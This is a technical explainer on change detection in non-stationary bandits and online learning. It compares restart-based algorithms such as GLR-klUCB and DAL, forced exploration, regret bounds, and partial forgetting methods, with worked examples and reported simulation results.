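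GLR-klUCB avoids this problem because GLR tries every split of the data and needs no window. Besson and colleagues compared it with CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB on a simulated problem with three arms whose means all change at four evenly spaced moments. They gave every algorithm the same base learner, klUCB, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 rounds:

- klUCB with no detector lost 2,425 units of reward, and a version that knew the change times lost 127.
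- GLR-klUCB lost 989 and restarted four times, once for each change.
- CUSUM-UCB lost about 1,250 to 1,270, depending on its settings. It restarts one arm at a time, and with the more sensitive setting it made 38 restarts per run, far more than there were changes.
- M-UCB with a window of 800 lost 7,726, over three times as much as klUCB with no detector, and restarted less than once per run. With the threshold they used, the two halves of the window must differ by about 0.25 on average, and the smallest change was 0.2.

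Besson and colleagues designed GLR-klUCB, so this isn't an independent comparison. But they also tried two settings each for CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, and M-UCB did better than klUCB alone on a second problem, in which one arm changes at a time. A setting that works on one problem can hurt performance on another, and a designer who doesn't know how the world will change can't tell which to choose.

### Why the agent must keep trying neglected arms

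UCB pulls an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best about 200 log t times in the first t rounds. At that rate, another 100 pulls require log t to rise by 0.5, so t must grow by 65%. That takes another 65,000 rounds from round 100,000, and another 650,000 from round 1,000,000. If a detector needs 100 new samples to notice a change in that arm, its delay grows in proportion to the length of the run, and so can the regret. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, make this argument for any base learner that pulls inferior arms only a logarithmic number of times.

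Forced exploration sets a minimum rate at which the agent samples each arm. If there are 10 arms and the agent spends 5% of its rounds on forced pulls, trying each arm in turn, it pulls every arm at least once every 200 rounds. A detector that needs 100 samples from an arm's new distribution then raises its alarm within about 20,000 rounds of the change, however long the agent has been running.

A delay of 20,000 rounds is still long. If arm B rises to 0.9 while the agent plays A at 0.6, the agent loses 6,000 units of reward before it detects the change. The forced pulls lose much less, about 450 units over 100,000 rounds at 5% exploration if the other nine arms are 0.1 worse than the best. Raising exploration to 20% would cut the delay to 5,000 rounds, but the forced pulls would then lose about 1,800 units per 100,000 rounds, even if nothing ever changed.

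The calculation above assumes that the base learner does not choose B, but in practice the delay is often shorter. When one pull of B returns a higher reward, UCB raises the top of B's interval, and the agent may pull B again soon afterward.

### Detection Augmented Learning

CUSUM-UCB, M-UCB and GLR-klUCB each came with their own regret proof, tied to one detector and one base learner. Huang and colleagues wanted a single proof for any combination, and Gerogiannis and colleagues extended their method beyond plain bandits under the name Detection Augmented Learning, or DAL. The designer picks a base learner, a detector and a schedule for forced exploration. With K arms and a share α of forced pulls, the agent works as follows:

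1. It divides the rounds since the last restart into cycles of K/α rounds, rounded up.
2. In the first K rounds of each cycle, it pulls every arm once and adds each reward to that arm's history.
3. After each forced pull, it runs the detector on that arm's history. If the detector raises an alarm, the agent clears the histories of all the arms, returns the base learner to its initial state and begins a new cycle.
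4. In the remaining rounds of the cycle, the base learner chooses the arms and learns from the rewards of its own choices.

With 10 arms and α = 5%, each cycle has 10 forced pulls followed by 190 rounds in which the base learner decides.

The base learner never uses the rewards from forced pulls. This wastes some data but lets the learner run between restarts exactly as it would in a stable world, so its existing regret bound still applies. The waste seems small. In simulations by Huang and colleagues with about ten changes per run, GLR-klUCB, whose base learner uses every reward, lost 976 units, compared with 972 for the same detector and learner kept separate.

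Discarding every arm's data when only one arm has changed may seem excessive, and the next section considers less drastic ways to forget old data. The designer also needs to know the length of the run, T. Otherwise, the agent can start with a guess, then double it and restart each time the run exceeds it.

### Where the regret comes from

We assume that α stays fixed and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 unit per round. To work out how much this agent loses in a world with N changes, Huang and colleagues add up four losses in their proof.

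**Forced exploration.** The agent makes about αT forced pulls, so it loses at most about αT units on them.

Suppose the detector needs d samples from a changed arm. The agent pulls that arm once every K/α rounds, so it detects the change after at most dK/α rounds. Over N changes, these delays add at most NdK/α to the regret.

**Relearning in each segment.** N changes divide a run of T rounds into N+1 stable segments, and the agent learns from scratch in each. In a stable world with K arms, a base learner such as UCB has regret at most of order $\sqrt{Kn\log n}$ over n rounds. The sum of these bounds is largest when every segment has length T/(N+1), so the total regret from relearning is at most of order $\sqrt{K(N+1)T\log T}$.

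In the proof, each false alarm or late detection counts as a loss of T units. Each of the K detectors raises a false alarm with probability at most δ in each of the N + 1 segments, and each of the N changes is detected late with probability at most δ. The expected loss is therefore at most $T\delta\,[K(N+1)+N]$, which equals K(N+1) + N units when δ = 1/T.

The designer can choose α to balance forced exploration against delay. The sum

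$$\alpha T + \frac{NdK}{\alpha}$$

is smallest when both parts are equal, which happens at

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{NKd}{T}},$$

and each part is then $\sqrt{NKdT}$. GLR needs a number of samples d that grows as log T, so the total is of order $\sqrt{NKT\log T}$, the same as for relearning. Apart from the logarithm, the regret grows as √(NKT).

With 10 arms, 5 changes, 10 million rounds and a detector that needs 100 samples, the best forced exploration rate α is about 2.2%. Forced exploration and detection delay each lose at most about 224,000 units of reward, relearning with UCB at most about 371,000, and failed detection at most about 65. The total is at most about 818,000, or 8% of the number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, the same calculation gives a bound of about 75,000, which is too large to be of much use.

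This choice of α requires the designer to know N. Besson and colleagues avoid that by letting the share of forced pulls rise with each alarm. During the k-th segment the agent uses

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_0\sqrt{\frac{kK\log T}{T}},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a constant. In effect, it explores as if the number of changes so far were the final number. Early changes take longer to detect than with the best fixed α, but the delays add up in proportion to $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{N}$, which is at most 2√N. The regret therefore keeps the same order.

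DAL's theorem has the same structure. For K arms it gives

$$R_T = \tilde O\!\left((N+1)\,R_B\!\left(\tfrac{T}{N+1}\right) + \bar\Delta\sqrt{K(N+1)T}\right),$$

where $R_B(n)$ is the base learner's regret over n rounds in a stable world, $\bar\Delta$ is the largest possible loss in one round, and $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

### How close is this to the best possible?

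The T/log T limit that Garivier and Moulines proved for agents that do very well in a stable world is one case of a general trade-off. As Besson and colleagues state it, an agent with regret R in a stable world must have regret of at least cT/R in some world with at most two changes, where c is a constant. The larger of R and cT/R is always at least √(cT), so no agent can guarantee regret below the order of √T. This limit doesn't depend on the number of changes N or the number of arms K, so it doesn't show whether regret has to grow with either.

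Huang and colleagues show that it does. For noise with variance factor σ², they prove that every agent has a regret of at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{27}\sqrt{(K-1)(N+1)T}$$

in some world with at most N changes. The bound is easiest to understand as N+1 separate bandit problems, one after another. In a stable world of n rounds, every agent can lose on the order of √(Kn). With n = T/(N+1), the losses from N+1 such problems add up to the order of √(K(N+1)T).

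Detecting and restarting therefore has the best possible growth in N, K and T, apart from a factor of √(log T). However, the upper bound isn't necessarily a good forecast of the loss. In the example with 10 million rounds, the lower bound is about 430 units for σ = 1/2, and the upper bound is about 818,000. The true worst-case loss could be anywhere between them.

The lower bound also holds for an agent that knows exactly when the changes occur, so it doesn't include the regret from detecting them. For problems in which the gaps between arms are fixed, Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows only as the logarithm of T. They suspect that no algorithm can reach it, because their proof leaves out the difficulty of reacting to unknown change times.

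### When changes are small or close together

The upper bounds require that at least one arm the agent monitors change by a minimum amount at each change-point, and that successive change-points be far enough apart.

Small changes take many more samples to detect, so Besson and colleagues' bound has the form $\sqrt{NKT\log T}/\Delta^2$, where Δ is the smallest change. Halving Δ quadruples the bound. The constants can also be large. For changes of at least 0.3 among 10 arms over 100,000 rounds, the window that Cao and colleagues derive for M-UCB is about 3,300 pulls of each arm. With 5% forced exploration, gathering that many would take about 660,000 rounds, more than six times the length of the run.

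Changes must be far enough apart for the detector to gather enough samples to raise an alarm, and then enough new ones to learn the new mean. If each step takes 100 samples from each of 10 arms, and 5% of rounds are forced pulls, changes must come at least 40,000 rounds apart. Huang and colleagues' proof requires gaps that grow at least as fast as √(T log T), which allows on the order of √(T/log T) changes in a run of T rounds.

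Gerogiannis and colleagues' theorem uses a much smaller share of forced pulls, $\alpha_k = \sqrt{kK}/(2\sqrt{T}\log^2 T)$, so the gaps must be much longer. With 10 arms and a detector that needs 100 samples before the first change, a single change can meet the assumption only in runs of more than about 180 billion rounds.

When changes come too close together, the detector misses some of them, and the proofs then allow for losing the whole remaining run. Huang and colleagues simulated what happens in practice, using five arms, 100,000 rounds, changes of 0.1 to 0.4 at random times, and 2,000 runs per setting. The table shows their results for klUCB with and without a GLR detector.

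| Average rounds between changes | Regret without detector | Regret with detector | Average changes missed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19,556 | 13,247 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 17,784 | 9,429 | 5.9 |
| 316 | 16,292 | 6,191 | 3.3 |
| 1,004 | 14,626 | 3,671 | 2.4 |
| 3,177 | 12,181 | 1,981 | 2.1 |
| 10,197 | 8,541 | 972 | 2.0 |

With changes every 32 rounds on average, the detector caught fewer than 6% of them, but restarting still reduced regret by about a third. With changes about 10,000 rounds apart, it caught an average of 7.7 of the 9.6 changes per run and raised 0.8 false alarms. When it missed a change, it usually recovered after about two changes, although the proofs allow for permanent failure. These simulations used a lower threshold than the theorem requires and a false-alarm setting of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the detector used the base learner's pulls as well as the forced ones.

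Some algorithms, such as AdSwitch from 2019, don't need to know N or assume that changes are large or far apart. AdSwitch stops playing arms that look inferior, but occasionally picks a change size at random and pulls a discarded arm enough times in a row to reveal a change of that size. Its regret is of order √(NKT log T). However, it is very slow to run, because the computation at each step grows as the cube of the number of past rounds. Besson and colleagues could run only a simplified version for 5,000 rounds. In a problem with three arms and four changes, it lost 1,339 units, compared with 270 for klUCB with no detector and 199 for GLR-klUCB.

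### DAL's tests on abrupt changes

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL in the October 2026 version of their paper on eleven benchmarks covering nine kinds of bandit problem. They averaged the results over 15 runs of 50,000 rounds each. Changes came at random times, with about 660, 76 or 8.7 per run on average, and at each change they drew new rewards at random. They compared DAL with algorithms that need to know how much the world changes and with algorithms that don't.

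In the reported results, DAL had lower regret than its competitors across these settings, whether it used GLR or the generalized Shiryaev-Roberts test as its detector. Its advantage was largest when changes were rare. When changes were frequent, DAL missed more of them and its lead narrowed.

It is hard to tell from these tests how far the results would generalize. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested their own method, and no one else appears to have repeated the comparison. They ran the competing algorithms with the settings from the original papers but gave DAL thresholds that its designers had already found to work well in simulations, so some of DAL's advantage may come from better tuning. They also did only fifteen runs, with only about nine changes in each.

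The tests also provide little evidence about forced exploration. Gerogiannis and colleagues used the schedule from their theorem unless they stated otherwise. For 50,000 rounds and 10 monitored actions, the first cycle of that schedule lasts about 165,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the run. An agent on that schedule would try each action once at the start and once after each restart, and would rarely make another forced pull in a run with nine changes. Any detection must then have relied mostly on the base learner's own pulls. In the problems with a finite number of actions, Gerogiannis and colleagues passed those pulls to the detector because this often speeds up detection.

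They say that this variant keeps DAL's theoretical properties, but their proof relies on resets that depend only on forced pulls. They leave proving a guarantee without a separate history of these pulls to future work. They also set the detector's false-alarm probability to $1/\sqrt{T}$, whereas the theorem needs it to be below 1/T. With the larger value, the proof's allowance for false alarms would be K(N+1)√T, which exceeds √(NKT).

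They also ran DAL on nine real datasets, again with 15 runs each. One has 11 settings for a processor's memory system, and others use stock prices, COVID-19 treatments and clicks on news articles. DAL was the best or close to the best on all of them. They inserted the abrupt changes in an online advertising dataset themselves, so that benchmark tests DAL with realistic rewards and artificial changes.

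### Spending less on forced exploration

The simplest way to lose less reward to forced exploration is to make fewer forced pulls than the theory recommends. Besson and colleagues tested this on thousands of random problems with five arms, 20,000 rounds and changes of 0.05 to 0.3. On average, klUCB with no detector lost 515 units. GLR-klUCB with the recommended amount of exploration, which starts at 5% of rounds, lost 611, so it did worse than klUCB alone. With half as much exploration it lost 404, and with a tenth as much it lost 252. CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB improved in the same way. In some of these problems the best arm may never have changed, in which case forced pulls could not have helped.

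Huang and colleagues tested whether the agent needs forced pulls by comparing a small amount with none in runs of 10 million rounds with about 126 changes. The agent detected 121.8 changes on average and lost 20,729 units with forced pulls, compared with 120.9 changes and 22,260 units without them. They take this as evidence that forced exploration protects the agent in long runs, but they made only 20 runs, and the difference is about the size of its standard error. The case for forced exploration rests mainly on the worst-case argument.

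That argument doesn't apply in some settings. If all arms change at the same moments, the agent can detect a change on the arm it is playing and restart learning on the others too. If means can only fall, a neglected arm can't become the best without the agent noticing. Besson and colleagues cite algorithms for both cases that use no forced exploration and whose regret grows only as log T on some problems.

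When the arms are related, the agent can detect changes in all of them by monitoring only a few. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same unknown weights for every action. If every other action can be built by scaling and adding the monitored ones, any change in the mean rewards must change the mean reward of at least one monitored action. DAL calls the monitored actions a covering set. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' experiments, monitoring 10 actions was enough for a problem with 100 actions of 10 numbers each. The part of the bound that comes from forced exploration and delay grows as the square root of the number of monitored actions, so monitoring 10 instead of 100 makes that part about three times smaller.

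But a large change in mean reward can be small on every action in the covering set. Suppose the probes are the actions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the weights change from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The mean reward of the action (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.5, but the first probe's mean stays at 0.5 and the second's rises only to 0.55. Detecting this change of 0.05 takes about 100 times as many samples as detecting a change of 0.5. DAL's theorem therefore still requires a minimum change in the mean reward of at least one probe.

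Other kinds of feedback allow even fewer probes. If an agent picks 3 of 12 items at a time and sees the result for each, 4 forced choices cover all of them. If it sees only the total, changes in different items can cancel out, so its forced choices must together be enough to work out every item's mean.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tried to direct forced pulls to the probes that seem to be changing. Their rule groups these pulls into blocks. In each block, the agent tries every probe once, then uses the remaining pulls on probes whose GLR statistic per observation is high or still uncertain. They tested this rule on linear bandits with a detector that used only forced pulls.

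| Rounds | Runs | Regret, probes in turn | Regret, directed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 15 | 3,055 | 3,083 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 8,176 | 7,775 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 13,975 | 12,251 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 20,989 | 18,320 |

Over a million rounds, the average delay for detected changes fell from 7,482 rounds to 3,288, and the agent detected 13.9 of 15.7 changes, up from 13.1. Regret fell by only 13% because the agent still has to relearn after every alarm.

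## How much should the agent forget after an alarm?

Relearning takes so long partly because most of the algorithms above discard all their data after an alarm. A global restart discards the data from every action, while a local restart discards only the data from the action whose detector raised the alarm. An agent can also keep the data it collected after the estimated change-point, or keep all its data and give the older data less weight.

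In the running example, GLR raises its alarm 102 pulls after arm A's mean drops from 0.6 to 0.3. Suppose the agent has enough data to know almost exactly that arm B's mean is 0.5, and that it keeps trying A until A's 95% interval lies wholly below B's. How long that takes after the alarm depends on what it kept:

| Data the agent keeps | Further pulls of A | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at full weight | about 5,750 | 1,150 |
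| Nothing (global restart) | 185 | 37 |
| B's data, and A's at 1% of its weight | 160 | 32 |
| B's data only (local restart) | 46 | 9 |
| B's data, and A's last 102 pulls | 0 | 0 |

The last row adds no regret because 102 pulls at 0.3 already put the top of A's interval at about 0.43. GLR already computes the estimated change-point, which is the split with the highest score. A small error in this estimate does little harm. If it is 20 pulls too early, the retained pulls average 0.35 instead of 0.30. GLR-klUCB still discards those 102 pulls. The test picks the split where the two sides differ most, so the pulls after it tend to exaggerate the change. Starting again from fresh data avoids this bias and makes a regret proof much simpler.

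### Restarting one arm or all of them

A global restart looks wasteful in this example because B hasn't changed, but it would help if the event that lowered A had also lowered B, from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent that restarted only A would then switch to B expecting 0.5, and it would need a second alarm, after roughly 100 pulls of B, to find out that A is now better. Local restarts save data when arms change separately, but they need a separate alarm for each changed arm.

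Besson and colleagues ran GLR-klUCB both ways on the two simulated problems and the random problems from the previous section. In the random problems, each arm had a 50% chance of changing at each change-point.

| Problem | Rounds | Regret, global | Regret, local | Restarts, global | Restarts, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm changes at a time | 20,000 | 460 | 465 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| One arm changes at a time | 100,000 | 1,420 | 1,403 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
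| All arms change together | 20,000 | 443 | 447 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| All arms change together | 100,000 | 989 | 1,058 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Random problems | 20,000 | 611 | 691 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The two versions did about equally well when one arm changed at a time, which is where local restarts should do best. They differed by only 17 units over 100,000 rounds, while the spread between runs was about 340. When all three arms changed together, the local version restarted an arm fewer than six times, so it missed more than half of the individual changes, but it lost little as a result.

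On the random problems, the global version lost about 12% less. Forced exploration is probably not the main reason. The local version restarts more often, and every restart of any arm raises the share of forced pulls in GLR-klUCB, but the gap was still 11% when Besson and colleagues cut forced exploration to a tenth. Their regret guarantee is also slightly weaker for local restarts.

They also describe an earlier experiment that one of them ran with other colleagues on nine bandit problems built from clicks on Yahoo's front page. Each arm is a news article, and most articles lose readers overnight. GLR-klUCB with local restarts and no forced exploration was among the best algorithms on all nine problems. Articles probably go stale separately, which suits local restarts, but the experiment did not test a version with global restarts.

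### How a wider set changes behavior

In problems with states, the agent is uncertain about whole distributions. Suppose an action leads from the current state to one of S next states with unknown probabilities p. After n tries, the agent has the observed frequencies $\hat p$. It can measure how far these may be from p by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. The maximum distance is 2, when the two distributions share no next state.

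The L1 distance is also twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. Leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, there are $2^S-2$ groups. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the results gives

$$\Pr(\lVert\hat p - p\rVert_1 \ge \epsilon) \le (2^S-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

With 10 next states, the radius of the 95% confidence set after $n$ samples is about $4.46/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.04 for 10,000 samples, 0.45 for 100 and 1.4 for 10. A restart that cuts the agent's data from 10,000 samples to 10 therefore expands the set from a small region around the estimate to one that includes most possible distributions.

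What the agent does with a wide set depends on how it plans. An optimistic agent, like UCB, plans for the best distribution in the set. A worst-case planner treats the same set as an ambiguity set and plans for the worst distribution in it. Suppose the action has an estimated 5% chance of reaching a state worth 1, a 5% chance of reaching a state worth 0, and a 90% chance of reaching one of eight states worth 0.5. A safe alternative is worth 0.45. A radius of r allows r/2 of the probability to move from one group of states to another, so the two agents value the risky action as follows:

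| Samples | Radius | Optimistic value | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With 10,000 samples, both agents choose the risky action. After an alarm cuts the evidence to 100 samples, the optimist rates that action even higher and tries it, which produces new data and shrinks the set again. The worst-case planner switches to the safe alternative. This protects the planner if the risky action has become dangerous, but it also stops the planner from collecting data about that action, so the set stays wide until forced exploration or another source provides new samples.

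### Raising a filter's covariance

Control engineers met the same problem decades ago. A Kalman filter tracks a quantity such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, and keeps both an estimate and a covariance, which describes how large its error is likely to be. For a single quantity, the covariance is one number P, the variance of the error. If the measurement noise has variance R, the filter moves its estimate toward each new measurement by a fraction

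$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

of the difference, and P then falls to (1 − K)P.

If the quantity never moves and R = 1, P is about 1/n after n measurements. After 10,000 measurements, each new one corrects about 0.01% of the error, so the filter adapts as slowly as a running mean. Raising P back to 1 makes the next measurement correct half of the error, and after nine measurements a tenth of the original error remains. Raising P to 0.01 instead gives the filter the same uncertainty it had after about 100 measurements. Most filters also add a little to P at every step to allow for ordinary movement, which is a form of constant forgetting.

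Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, combined a Kalman filter with a likelihood-ratio test for systems whose state can jump by an unknown amount at an unknown time, such as when a component fails or a vehicle turns abruptly. The test estimates the time and size of the jump, so a filter can add the estimated jump to its state estimate and also raise its covariance to reflect the remaining uncertainty. The exact test needs more and more parallel filters as time passes, so Willsky and Jones also discussed a version that considers only recent jump times.

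Adaptive controllers face the same difficulty. They learn how a machine responds to commands, often by recursive least squares. This method maintains a covariance that shrinks with data until new measurements barely change the estimates. Covariance resetting returns the covariance to a large value, either on a schedule or when prediction errors grow.

*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes a related problem in a bank of Kalman filters. Each filter assumes a different model of the system, and Bayes' rule updates the probability of each model. When a model has been wrong for a long time, its probability becomes so small that it recovers very slowly, and rounding errors can set it to exactly zero, from which it never recovers. Willsky's remedy is to set a lower limit between 0.001 and 0.00001 on every probability, and the choice of limit had little effect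 on the results.

In the running example, suppose A's mean is 0.6 under one model and 0.3 under the other, and the first model has been right for 1,000 pulls. Without a floor, it takes over 1,000 pulls after the drop for the second model to become more probable. With a floor of 0.001, it takes about 38. The floor works much like CUSUM's reset at zero, which also limits how much evidence against a change can build up.

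Willsky also found that a filter based on the wrong model can drift so far from the truth that it still predicts badly when its model becomes right. He therefore reset a filter to the most probable model's estimate whenever the filter's probability fell below a threshold such as 0.01.

### Averaging over possible change times

The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of steps since the last change, instead of choosing a single change-point. At each step, a run either grows by one or ends, which resets the run length to zero. The designer supplies the probability of a change at each step, which is 1/λ if changes come λ steps apart on average and are equally likely at every step.

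When an observation arrives, the method computes its probability under each run length, using only the data from that run. It multiplies each run length's probability by this number and by the chance that the run continues, and moves the remaining probability to a run length of zero. To predict, it averages the predictions from all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

For arm A, suppose the designer expects a change every 10,000 pulls and considers every mean equally likely after a change. If the rewards match their averages, then 30 pulls after the drop the agent gives a recent change only about a 5% probability, and its estimate of A's mean is still 0.58. After 50 pulls the probability is about 60%, and after 70 pulls it is about 98%, with an estimate of 0.31. The agent forgets its old data within a few dozen pulls without raising an alarm. Unlike GLR, the method has no guaranteed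 limit on false alarms, and its speed depends on the designer's guess of λ.

Adams and MacKay tried their method on 4,050 measurements of the magnetic response of rock, taken during the drilling of a well, with λ = 250. The most probable run length fell to zero where the readings jumped from one layer of rock to the next. Predictions became less certain right after each jump because they relied only on the few readings from the new layer.

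The work per step grows with the number of possible run lengths. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least probable ones once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on the typical run length instead of the whole history. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the method to bandits. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a plausible mean for each arm from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. When a short run length is probable, the draws vary more, so the agent explores more. Besson and colleagues note that the 2013 algorithm has no theoretical guarantee.

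The method assumes that the parameters after a change are independent of those before it. Once the agent is sure of a change, it learns from scratch, as after a full restart.

### Tempering the posterior

*Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that makes the agent forget only part of the past. When the method detects a change, it tempers the agent's posterior, which is the probability distribution that describes what the agent believes about its model after seeing the data. Tempering means raising the posterior to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. For a normal distribution, this leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by β.

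A posterior is a product with one factor for each observation, so raising it to the power β multiplies each observation's weight by β. Tempering a posterior built from 10,000 samples with β = 0.01 leaves it with the weight of 100 samples and makes its interval ten times wider. For the single-quantity Kalman filter, this is exactly the same as multiplying the variance P by 100.

To decide whether something has changed, the method compares how probable each new batch of data is under the old posterior and under the tempered posterior. It uses the tempered posterior if that makes the data more probable by enough to outweigh the prior odds against a change. A single batch may contain too little evidence to decide, so Li and colleagues track several possible histories of changes at once, which lets the method reverse an earlier decision when later data favor another history.

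The choice of β affects detection as well as forgetting. On a basketball player's movements, mild tempering (β closer to 1) led to many detected changes, each followed by a small adjustment, while stronger tempering led to fewer detected changes and larger adjustments. The model followed the player either way, which suggests that a poor choice of β is not disastrous. For example, tempering by 0.1 twice leaves the same weight as tempering by 0.01 once.

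Li and colleagues compared partial resets with three alternatives. The table shows the average prediction error on three data streams and the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of labeled photographs, which they rotated, shifted and scaled every few batches.

| Forgetting | Malware | Gas sensors | Electricity prices | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.249 | 0.166 | 66.7% |
| Full reset after a detected change | 0.127 | 0.243 | 0.125 | 67.3% |
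| Constant forgetting | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 69.8% |
| Partial reset after a detected change | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.073 | 69.2% |

The full reset is a version of Adams and MacKay's method that Li and colleagues adapted to prediction. On the gas sensors, it was barely better than never forgetting, and its error was more than twice that of a partial reset. On the photographs, constant forgetting did as well as partial resets. Li and colleagues suggest this is because they spaced the changes fairly evenly, which suits a fixed rate of forgetting. They designed the partial reset and compared it with only one full-reset method, so the size of its advantage on other data is uncertain.

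### When old data help and when they mislead

Old data reduce noise but pull the estimate toward the old value. Suppose an arm's mean shifts by Δ, each reward has variance σ², and the agent keeps old data with a total weight of w pulls and adds m new pulls. If the old data are plentiful, almost all the noise comes from the new pulls, and the average squared error of the agent's estimate is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + \Delta^2 w^2}{(w+m)^2}.$$

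The error is smallest at $w = \sigma^2/\Delta^2$, whatever $m$ is. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, and at that variance the best weight is about 3 pulls for a shift of 0.3 and 100 pulls for a shift of 0.05. Tempering 10,000 samples by 0.01 leaves a weight of 100 pulls, which is about right for a small shift but far too much after a drop like arm A's.

With the weight of 100, A's interval also excludes the true mean of 0.3 just after the alarm. It runs from about 0.46 to 0.73, which is ten times wider than before, and the agent needs nearly 400 more pulls before it includes 0.3. Similarly, widening an ambiguity set around the old estimate helps a worst-case planner only if the wider set contains the new distribution. A radius of 0.45 is enough only if no more than about a fifth of the probability has moved.

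Another weakness of a fixed β is that it leaves more weight on old data the longer the world was stable. After a million pulls, tempering by 0.01 leaves the weight of 10,000 pulls. A designer can avoid this by setting the remaining weight directly, for example by always cutting the old data to the weight of 10 pulls.

For a single mean, old data hardly matter if the agent keeps the data from after the change. GLR with a threshold of 18.4 needs about $9.2/\Delta^2$ pulls to detect a shift of size $\Delta$, while the best weight for the old data is equivalent to $0.25/\Delta^2$ pulls. So by the time of the alarm, the new data outweigh the old by a factor of about 37, whatever the size of the shift.

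In models with many parameters, an alarm can come before the agent has learned any one of them well, because evidence from all the parameters adds up. Suppose d parameters shift by similar amounts, each observation is equally informative about all of them, and a test raises its alarm when the total evidence reaches h. The ratio of new data to the best weight for old data is then about 2h/d. With h = 18.4, the ratio is 37 for one parameter but only 0.3 for 128 parameters, the number of features in the gas-sensor data. A real test on 128 parameters would need a higher threshold, so the true ratio would be larger. Even so, this calculation helps explain why full resets did so badly on those data.

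A full restart is therefore best when the change is large, the model is simple, or the agent can keep its data from after the change. Partial forgetting is better when the agent has many parameters to relearn and the change is small or affects few of them. It also loses less after a false alarm.

### Replanning after a small change

An agent in an environment with many states has to both forget data and recompute its plan, and the best choice for one may not suit the other. Suppose a detector finds that one action in one state now leads somewhere else. A local restart can keep the data from every other state and action, but repairing the old plan may still take a lot of computation.

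Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, show that keeping values up to date after small changes can take a lot of computation, even when the planner knows every change exactly. In their setting, an agent acts for H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, and each update moves probability between two next states for one action in one state. They prove that keeping an approximately correct value for the starting state can take an average time per update close to S × A × H. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that is on the order of 200,000 operations per update. Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles have no algorithm much faster than trying every combination.

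Small changes can require this much computation because making one state more valuable may change the best action in almost every other state. In the hardest cases, a faster method could not determine whether the best plan earns at least H/4 or at most H/100. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating. Updating after a new action is added is much easier, and the time it takes depends on H and the required precision but not on the number of states. A new action can never make a state's best plan worse, so values only rise.

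These are worst cases, and many real changes affect only nearby states. The result also concerns computation, not data, so an agent can keep most of its samples and still have to recompute its plan from scratch.

### Matching the response to the harm

A test for change detects a difference but does not measure how much damage it does. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) proposes Drift2Act, a system that chooses among responses of different strength for a deployed classifier. The mildest is recalibration, which adjusts how confident the model is without changing what it has learned. The next is adaptation to recent data without labels. Stronger responses are asking people for labels, returning to an earlier version of the model or retraining it. The system can also abstain and hand cases to a person.

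Drift2Act first collects warning signs that need few labels or none. It compares the model's internal representation of recent inputs with a fixed reference set, and checks whether the model has become less certain. When some labels are available, it also checks whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy. It then uses these signs to compute a probability for each of four explanations: nothing has changed, the inputs have changed, the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or the change affects only one subgroup.

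The system then labels a random sample from the last N cases and computes an upper limit on the model's error rate over all N. If the limit is below a threshold set by the designer, the model keeps working and the system uses only minor corrections. If the limit is above the threshold, the model stops making unchecked predictions and the system moves on to stronger responses. The system can use only a limited number of labels, and after each retraining or return to an earlier version, it must wait before doing either again.

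The upper limit holds at all times at once with a chosen probability, as long as the system picks the cases to label at random. With that probability, the model never makes unchecked predictions while its error rate over the last N cases is above the threshold. However, the average over the window can stay low after a recent jump in errors. If N is 1,000 and the error rate jumped from 5% to 50% only 100 cases ago, the average is still 9.5%, so a threshold of 10% might not yet be reached. The limit is also loose when there are few labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model with a 5% error rate among 50 labeled cases has an upper limit of about 22% at 95% confidence, compared with about 14% for 200 cases. Limits that hold at all times are looser still, so the system can hand a good model's cases to people because it has too few labels.

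Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on tissue images from different hospitals, on pictures in different artistic styles, and on an artificial stream. They report almost no unsafe operation with moderate use of resources, and better results than alarms alone, constant adaptation or retraining on a schedule. The system's designers ran these comparisons themselves. The guarantee covers only when the model may keep working, not whether the system will pick the right repair.

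## Does detecting and restarting work in reinforcement learning with states?

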